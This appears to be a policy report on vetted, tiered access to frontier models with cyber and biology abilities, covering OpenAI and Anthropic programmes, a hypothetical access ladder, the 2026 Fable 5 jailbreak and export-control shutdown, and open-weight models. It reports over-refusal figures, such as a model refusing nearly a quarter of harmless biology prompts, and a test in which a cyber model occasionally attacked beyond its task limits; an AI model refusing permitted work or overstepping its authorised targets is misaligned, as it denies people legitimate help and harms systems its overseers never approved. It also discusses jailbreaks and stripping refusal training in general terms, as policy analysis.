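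By May, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program had three settings. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner to find affected versions. A vetted user of the same model got the exploit, but the model refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, wrote a program to do that and tested it on a local server.

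In August, OpenAI named the levels Blue and Red. They loosen different safeguards. Blue gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading general model of the time, without the separate programs that screen requests for signs of misuse. The model still refused some requests because of its training. Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its models on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95.0 percent. The previous specialist model answered 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. Blue therefore does almost nothing for the most sensitive work, but it helps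 with everyday defensive tasks that the screening would otherwise have blocked. OpenAI wrote this test itself, and it measures how often a model responds, not how often the answer works.

The table shows the conditions in late November 2026.

| | Blue | Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Adults with an eligible paid plan; organisations; governments | Approved businesses and enterprises | Red organisations that OpenAI approves separately for this model |
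| What OpenAI verifies | A person's identity, or a company's registration details and suitability | Eligibility for advanced work, in a separate review | Approval for the model and the required security set-up |
| Account security | For individuals, a hardware security key and a second secure way to sign in | Single sign-on, a company login that the organisation controls | Also accepts API requests only from registered network addresses, by default |
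| What the model will do | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis and checks on patches, with fewer refusals on older models | Exploit development and authorised attacks on live systems, with fewer refusals on the newest general models too | Finds and exploits unknown flaws |
| What stays blocked | Most advanced attack requests | Some high-risk requests | Some high-risk requests |

At every level, customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They need a separate agreement to resell the access or build it into a product for outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets firms such as Cisco, IBM and CrowdStrike put the models into their security products and services.

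A company applies by filling in a form and then completing a business check with Persona. OpenAI then reviews whether the company is suitable. Even after approval, nobody at the company has access until an administrator switches it on for particular staff or projects, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A large bank can therefore give access to its twelve security testers without giving it to thousands of other employees.

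The hardware key is a small physical device that the user must have to sign in, which makes a stolen password much less useful. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because someone could copy it to another device.

OpenAI has kept its newest models at the stricter level, Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two GPT-6 models, but users need Red for the same on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI has also tightened the rules for individuals. In August, it offered both levels to those it approved. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have it as an exception.

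### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two danger levels. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. It also helped them build working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers. The company sent 304 critical Linux findings to the software's maintainers with proposed patches, according to Mehraj's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a Reuters report.

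The model completed 95 percent of its tasks in a test against common business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that in another test, without access to a program's source code, it found 40.3 percent of the vulnerabilities. That was better than OpenAI's general models, but it still missed more than half, so a defender can't assume a system is safe because the model found nothing.

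Another test measured whether the model stays within the limits of its task when it has a chance to break them. GPT-6 Cyber stayed within them 99.93 percent of the time, compared with 94.49 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. It strayed about once in 1,400 attempts instead of once in 18. Customer checks can't reduce this risk, because an honest tester could give a proper instruction and the model could still attack the wrong machine. OpenAI therefore also monitors the model for such behaviour.

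Access began with a small group. Mehraj reported that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, but in late November those customers still needed separate approval.

A model with a Critical rating can still be released to the public. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released widely in September, has the same rating, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*. OpenAI decided that stronger safeguards made a wide release acceptable, and limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to vetted customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said testers would get those abilities first and Blue users later, and most Blue users were still waiting in late November.

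This arrangement depends heavily on the safeguards. Anyone who finds a reliable way around Astra's refusals can, without proving their identity, get abilities that OpenAI otherwise gives only to vetted companies.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It did not release the model publicly, because the model could build exploits for the flaws it found.

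The partners, which included Microsoft, Google and Apple, found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare.

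Anthropic chose Project Glasswing partners mainly by how much harm an attack on them could do. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*. OpenAI's Blue level is open to any adult who meets its conditions and passes review, while Glasswing is closer to denying access by default.

On June 9, less than three months after the first limited release of Mythos, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos, but its safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Existing Mythos users got Mythos 5.

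In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model. Fable has the cyber and biology safeguards and Mythos does not, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an entry in a business directory. Both cost the same. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme for cybersecurity or one for life sciences, and enterprise customers can also reach it through Anthropic's security product. A company that only wants help with general office work or programming can't get Mythos.

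Glasswing's results show how much a small group of skilled users can find, but not whether the vetting was necessary. Nobody knows what attackers would have done with the model if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April.

### Vetted access in biology

At first, only companies in the United States could apply for access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved staff in a secure environment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

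It now has two levels, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading the literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers more advanced biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery has stricter monitoring than Research, even though Discovery covers less sensitive work. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a supplier needs to monitor a customer more closely when it has investigated that customer less. A graded system therefore doesn't have to make every condition stricter at each step.

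OpenAI runs another programme for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. Applicants must prove their affiliation and their authority to apply, and confirm that they have controls against insider misuse and a named person who oversees the access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion, under the terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. A university or drug company may already have controls against insider misuse, but a start-up with four employees would probably have to create them.

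### Grading the request as well as the model

Most biological questions are harmless, even when the model answering them could help with something dangerous. A supplier could therefore check each request as well as the customer, and apply the stricter rule only to requests on dangerous topics.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, published a test designed for this approach in July. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts in three groups:

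- 249 concern the few topics most relevant to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens. Models should refuse them for practically everyone, and developers should remove the material from training data.
- 149 concern research with both good and harmful uses, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Verified scientists whose institutions supervise them should get answers.
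- 144 concern ordinary biology or general facts about risky subjects. Models should answer them for anybody.

Under such a system, a classifier would decide which group a question belongs to, and the service would check whether the account has the right approval. A virologist and a member of the public could get the same help with cell biology from the same model, but only the virologist would get detailed help with virus engineering. Neither would get help with obtaining a dangerous pathogen.

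Marshall and colleagues tested how 52 models treat ordinary users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of the prompts in the two sensitive groups, the most of any model, but also nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. Most of these mistaken refusals involved topics close to the dangerous ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6 percent of the sensitive prompts, so users can go to a more permissive model if a cautious one refuses them.

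The results also changed within weeks. When the team repeated the test on four models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on sensitive prompts had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. Grok 4.20's had also fallen, while Claude Opus 4.8's had hardly changed. A regulator that approved a supplier's safeguards in May could have been relying on outdated results by July.

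No model in the test had information on whether the person asking was a verified scientist, so the results show how models respond to the public, but not whether graded access would work. Marshall and colleagues list several obstacles to graded access. Scientists might share their accounts, and impostors might fake an affiliation. Institutions differ in how well they supervise research and how much monitoring they can manage. Verifying somebody's identity also doesn't reveal what they intend to do.

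OpenAI's biology terms partly address these problems. A named supervisor and a duty to report misuse give the institution a reason to watch its own staff. But the terms depend on the institution's honesty and competence.

### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is a hypothetical design for cybersecurity. It borrows features from the existing programmes, but no company or government uses it as a whole.

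| Level | What the model will do | Check on the user | Monitoring | Refusal and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open | Explains security concepts and finds common mistakes in code | An account, but no identity document | Automatic filters for obvious abuse | The user can report a mistaken refusal |
| 2. Verified person | Writes a test exploit for a published flaw, for use on the person's own machine | Identity document, minimum age of 18, hardware key | The supplier links one person's requests over time | The supplier gives a reason, and a member of staff reviews the decision within a week |
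| 3. Approved organisation | Tests live systems by attacking them | Company and owners, named staff, written permission from each system's owner | Only registered network addresses and listed targets; logs kept for a year | Written reasons, and an outside reviewer decides within 30 days |
| 4. Exceptional | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Case-by-case approval and an inspection of the applicant's own security | Specialists watch the work live in a closed environment | Most applicants get a refusal but can ask the supplier to run a test for them |

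The levels describe what the user can get the model to do. A very capable model can serve someone at Level 1 if its safeguards reliably block everything above that level.

A 19-year-old computer security student could do most of her course at Level 1. To reproduce a known flaw on her laptop, she would need Level 2, which requires showing an identity document and buying a hardware key. She couldn't get Level 3 as an individual, but her university could apply and let her attack a practice network under supervision. A 17-year-old classmate would have to stay at Level 1, however skilled he was.

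The second user works for a small firm that a hospital has hired to test its network. His firm passes the company check once. For this job, the hospital must also sign a list of the servers he may attack and the dates. The supplier confirms this by calling the hospital on a number the supplier looked up itself, since a criminal could provide a false one. If the tester mistypes an address, the service blocks the attack. It also blocks him from testing a scanner manufacturer's cloud server that the hospital's equipment depends on, because the hospital can't give permission for somebody else's system.

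If ransomware gets into the hospital's network on a Saturday night, a 30-day appeal is too slow. The ladder would therefore need an emergency route, perhaps through response firms that the supplier approved in advance.

An anonymous reseller could use Level 1 within normal limits. Level 2 should exclude it, because the person who shows the passport would not be the person making the requests. But the reseller could pay somebody to pass the check and relay customers' questions through that account. Monitoring might eventually reveal this, for instance if one supposed student asked about dozens of unrelated projects in five languages. Level 3 is harder to evade because the reseller would need permission from the owner of every target. A reseller willing to identify its customers could instead register as a supplier and put each of them through the same checks.

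The ladder has at least one weakness that monitoring can't fix. A tester with full permission might find a new flaw in software that thousands of other hospitals also use. If he sold the flaw instead of reporting it, nothing in the logs would look wrong until someone used it.

### Who decides which defenders to trust?

At present, the companies decide who gets access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk and intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An honest person could therefore be refused because OpenAI didn't think their work was important enough. A subscription or a large contract doesn't guarantee access.

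OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Both sell security products, and both decide whether firms that might compete with those products can use their best models. That doesn't mean they have treated rivals unfairly, but outsiders have no easy way to find out.

Applicants have little protection against mistakes. OpenAI's support staff can't override or explain a failed verification, whether of an individual or an organisation. The company once removed Blue access from some people because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but they had to apply again with no guarantee of success.

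A supplier has good reason to keep some details secret when it refuses an applicant, since an impostor could learn from a precise explanation what to fake next time. The supplier could still say whether the problem was the document, the employer or the planned use. An outside reviewer could see the full record in confidence. Suppliers could also publish how many applicants they accept and refuse, broken down by the applicants' country and size, which would make favouritism easier to detect.

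### Foreign and small organisations

Glasswing began with large American technology companies and expanded to organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, Japan, Germany and South Korea. The newer partners reportedly include Samsung, the payment network Swift, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*. Foreign organisations could therefore qualify, but the ones named are large and important.

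Location can still rule people out. OpenAI says it can't approve people in some places for Daybreak under its current identity and eligibility requirements. A security researcher there may have an excellent record and a valid passport and still be unable to apply. GPT-Rosalind's academic plan is only for American universities. Government action can also interrupt access, as it did for Mythos 5 in the summer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

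Strict checks can exclude small organisations and independent researchers. A rural hospital will never meet a standard based on harm to 100 million people, yet ransomware gangs often attack hospitals with weak defences. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red, though people who work alone find many important flaws. For a small firm, single sign-on, insider controls and a named supervisor could cost more than the model.

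Giving software makers access helps because one patch can protect all their customers. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned in SC Media that organisations should prepare for patches to arrive faster than they can install them. A hospital without a security team may gain least, because somebody still has to install each patch, and attackers can study the patch to learn what the flaw was.

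A regulator could require the largest suppliers to reserve some access for small organisations, with free verification and a shared team of testers. It could also let a professional body or university sponsor an independent researcher. The sponsor would need to accept some responsibility, or people would sell sponsorships.

### When yesterday's danger becomes ordinary

An ability that seems exceptional when a model first appears may be widely available within months. Anthropic predicted in June that other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that some might release them with weaker safeguards. Sherlock described Glasswing as a rehearsal for general release, in which Anthropic widened access one group at a time to see whether anything went wrong.

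The supplier should relax its checks on an ability once attackers have an equally good alternative that they can afford to run, as with a threshold set relative to open-weight models. It should also consider whether defenders have had time to patch the flaws the model can find. Hospitals often keep old equipment for years, so a model that can be used to attack that equipment can remain dangerous long after its release.

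Restrictions also tend to stay in place if nobody has to justify them. Each restriction could expire after six months unless the supplier published new evidence for keeping it. For the most dangerous abilities, access could instead stay narrow until an evaluator agreed to widen it.

When an ability moves to a tier with lighter checks, its existing users should have fewer duties too. Requiring permission letters makes little sense for something a student can do with a free account.

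### Should the government do the vetting?

A government could check criminal records, intelligence about foreign agents and the real owners of companies, all of which an AI company may be unable to see. A defender could apply once to the government instead of separately to every supplier. The government has no security product to protect from competitors. In many countries, a refused applicant could also challenge the decision in court.

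But a government has interests of its own. Its intelligence agencies may want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret to exploit it, while a defender wants to fix it. Officials could favour domestic companies, or refuse a researcher who had embarrassed them. A central list of everyone with access would also be a valuable target for spies. Vetting could be slow, and officials who didn't understand the models might give people access to capabilities they didn't need.

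These objections are strongest at the lower levels, where there may be hundreds of thousands of applicants and the potential harm is smaller. Companies could run those checks under published rules, and applicants could appeal to an independent body. At the highest level there would be few applicants, and a hostile state would have the most to gain from obtaining access, so the government's information would be more useful.

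A government could also run the most powerful model itself and use it to test the computer systems of hospitals or power companies for flaws on request. The hospitals and companies would get a list of flaws without handling the model. This would protect organisations that could never pass a strict security inspection, but it would also give a state one of the most powerful hacking tools, so somebody outside that government would need to check how it was used.

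## What happened when the US government restricted models by nationality?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful AI models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Most customers had no access for almost three weeks.

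### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before Commerce acted, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a much milder system. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA would apply a secret capability threshold, using classified tests to decide which models were skilled enough at cyberattack to count as "covered frontier models".

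Participation was voluntary. A developer could ask whether a model under development was covered, let officials test it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and select those partners together with the government. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised a compulsory licence for releasing a model. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate.

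Officials had 60 days to design the tests and the voluntary framework, so neither was due until August 1. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, there was no threshold to check it against. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

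### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that its researchers had found in Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but offering no details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

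Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. A company normally applies for such a licence by naming the recipient and the purpose. That can work for a shipment of chips, but Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

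### Why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had begun asking for identity documents only in April, and only from selected users.

Asking every user for identity documents would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic would have needed proof of immigration status, which an ordinary identity check does not collect. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A French engineer with a green card could therefore use Fable, but one on a temporary work visa could not. Both would show a French passport, and either might also have an American driving licence.

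It would also have needed to know where people were, because the words "any destination worldwide", read literally, covered an American citizen using the model from Paris.

Many people also reached the models through a cloud company or another customer's product, so Anthropic might see only a business account. National Law Review noted that a customer could have built Fable into internal tools, sales systems or autonomous agents that pass requests on automatically.

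Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, had developers working from Canada. A check on the company would have shown a US business, but some of the people using the model were foreigners abroad.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such a ban locks out most engineers at the leading laboratories, because up to 70 percent of their technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

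Anthropic might have been able to keep a few customers connected, such as federal agencies that had already checked their employees' citizenship. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose. But it was also the cautious choice, because Anthropic had only hours to act and a mistake could bring criminal penalties.

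### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce can send one without first consulting the public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

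Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services. But the firm found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners.

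Export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical plans to a Chinese colleague in the same room, the law may treat this as an export to China, called a "deemed export". The rule applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. The legal dispute is therefore about whether answering a foreign person's prompt counts as releasing the model.

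Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release.

Commerce had also taken a narrower view of cloud services in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website in June. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

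The government could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Large-scale distillation of Claude was already happening that month, but the companies were collecting answers and did not obtain the weights.

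Another theory treats the models' answers as the export. Rozenshtein notes that controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use certain restricted items, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. Commerce could then restrict dangerous answers, but most others would be uncontrolled. To justify blocking all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. Lutnick also named the models in his letter, rather than any type of answer.

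Export law fits model weights much better than it fits chatbot use. Whoever receives the weights has the technology itself, so a control on them could cover foreign employees who handle them without covering chatbot users. The diffusion rule of January 2025 had made this distinction for closed models, and it exempted published weights.

Legion sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It described the harm to its business as existential, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argues in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. Mayer Brown warns that if Commerce can control remote access under current law, it could also require licences for many online services outside AI,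 such as tools that look for flaws in software.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-led the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account of the government's view. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and by his account it turned to export controls only after the company refused. An official told Axios that other models did not raise the same concern because none surpassed Mythos's level.

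Some lawyers thought it was reasonable to act quickly. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the argument that if officials believed foreigners could unlock such abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a later account, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code to show how a flaw could be exploited.

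Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts reached similar conclusions.

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders need a model to answer. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting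 flaws, SC Media reported. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, called for a more transparent process in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls*.

On the jailbreak itself, the public evidence favours Anthropic. A technique that gets from Fable what anyone can get from a small public model gives an attacker very little. The government's stronger argument concerned the other abilities that the safeguards blocked. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a more serious bypass would expose more dangerous abilities than the same bypass in GPT-5.5. Whether this justified the order depends on whether the small bypass made a serious one likely, and the government published no evidence that it did. Anthropic said thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expected someone to find one eventually.

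Anthropic also objected to the standard. It suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so hardly any advanced model could stay on sale if one narrow bypass were enough to recall it. It wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process for blocking unsafe models, and did not object to the government having that power.

### Lists of trusted partners

On June 26, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let the company provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong people and found the safeguards for these organisations adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return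 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government trusted the people who would use it. Commerce had also stopped distinguishing between these users by nationality. A foreign analyst at a listed power company could use Mythos 5, while an American freelance programmer could use neither model.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day but gave access only to a small group of partners. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited access at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), went further, saying the administration had approved the customers, who numbered about 20.

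OpenAI said it had received a request, whereas Anthropic had received a binding order. But OpenAI's request came just after a competitor had lost its best models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days earlier. A person familiar with the Anthropic dispute had already told Axios that the result was a de facto licensing system.

Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack, but it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. This result may help explain why officials wanted a limited release. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. The company hoped to release Sol more widely within weeks.

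### What Anthropic promised

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Fable would send blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

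Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it built in response.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
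- It would help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

The government first restricted who could use Fable, but the published settlement dealt almost entirely with testing the model and improving its safeguards. None of the commitments involved checking users' nationality or identity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, whose exact terms remain undisclosed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

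Anthropic separately began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would rate them by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take and how easily others could discover them. With such a scale, both sides could have argued more precisely in June.

Access to Mythos 5 was restored more slowly. At the end of June, only the approved US organisations had regained it, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American and foreign partners.

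Foreign developers used the interruption to advertise. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser present these announcements as responses to the American order. Z.ai must have trained its model well before June 12, so it didn't build the model in response to the order. But the order made the sales pitch more persuasive, because hospitals and banks abroad now had a concrete reason to keep a second supplier.

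### Sorting users with more warning

The June directive differed from a KYC rule with a capability threshold. Commerce named two models without setting a capability level that other developers could measure their own models against. It also did not ask Anthropic to judge the risk each customer posed, so Legion's Canadian programmers needed a licence even though an American ransomware criminal living in the United States did not.

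The directive showed that Anthropic, a large provider, could not separate its users by nationality within hours. A KYC rule would probably give companies months to prepare, so a provider could collect proof of citizenship or residence when people signed up. It could also require business customers to check their own staff and clients, and to confirm with each request that the user was eligible. Nobody tried these checks in June, so the episode can't show how well they would work or how many people would refuse to give an AI company their immigration papers.

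The June 26 list was easier to apply because the government approved organisations, which already know who works for them. It took two weeks to produce and covered one model that few organisations had been using. This method would be much harder to extend to Fable's public users, since a student or an independent researcher may not belong to an organisation that could be listed.

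## Why does a downloaded model escape the rule?

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in one evening because every copy ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Z.ai could not have done the same with GLM-5.2, which it released with open weights that month, because anyone could download the model and run it on their own machines. A KYC rule depends on a supplier between the user and the model, and a person with a private copy no longer needs a supplier.

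### What the developer can no longer do

The table compares a closed model with a private copy of an open-weight model, meaning one that somebody has downloaded and runs for themselves.

| Step | Closed model | Private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | The developer can demand an account and a document | The user needs no account, and can get the file from someone else |
| Log activity | The developer can record prompts and answers | Prompts never reach the developer |
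| Refuse a request | Refusal training and separate filters | Refusal training only, which the user can remove |
| Suspend a user | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Fix a weakness | The developer updates the service for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but users can keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can delete its own file, but other copies still work |

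A host can still take most of these steps on its own service, but its customers can leave and download the model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI sent nothing to Z.ai's service, so Z.ai had no record of what the testers asked. A criminal group could run the model the same way, and Z.ai would have no record of its requests either.

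Whoever runs a downloaded model takes over the developer's job of overseeing its use. Organisations that install GLM-5.2 have to manage access, logging and monitoring themselves, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, has no good reason to do so.

Many honest users want open models because no supplier is involved. They can keep their data private, and no provider can change or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A company like Legion, which lost access to Fable overnight in June, would have kept a downloaded model.

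### Copies, licences and safeguards

A developer can delete a published model from its own page, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can share further copies that work as well as the original. To recall the model, the developer would have to find everyone who has a copy, and it has no complete list of them.

A licence doesn't solve this. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets people use, alter and resell the model for any purpose. Some developers choose stricter terms and can sue a user who breaks them, but first they have to learn that someone broke the terms and who it was, and they can't see who is running a private copy or what for. A licence can influence a company that has a reputation and assets to lose, but a gang that already risks prison for extortion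 has little reason to fear being sued for breaking one.

Someone with a private copy doesn't have to install filters, so the only safeguard left is the refusal training built into the weights. AISI says people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Anthropic's researchers made a version of GLM-5.3 that refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

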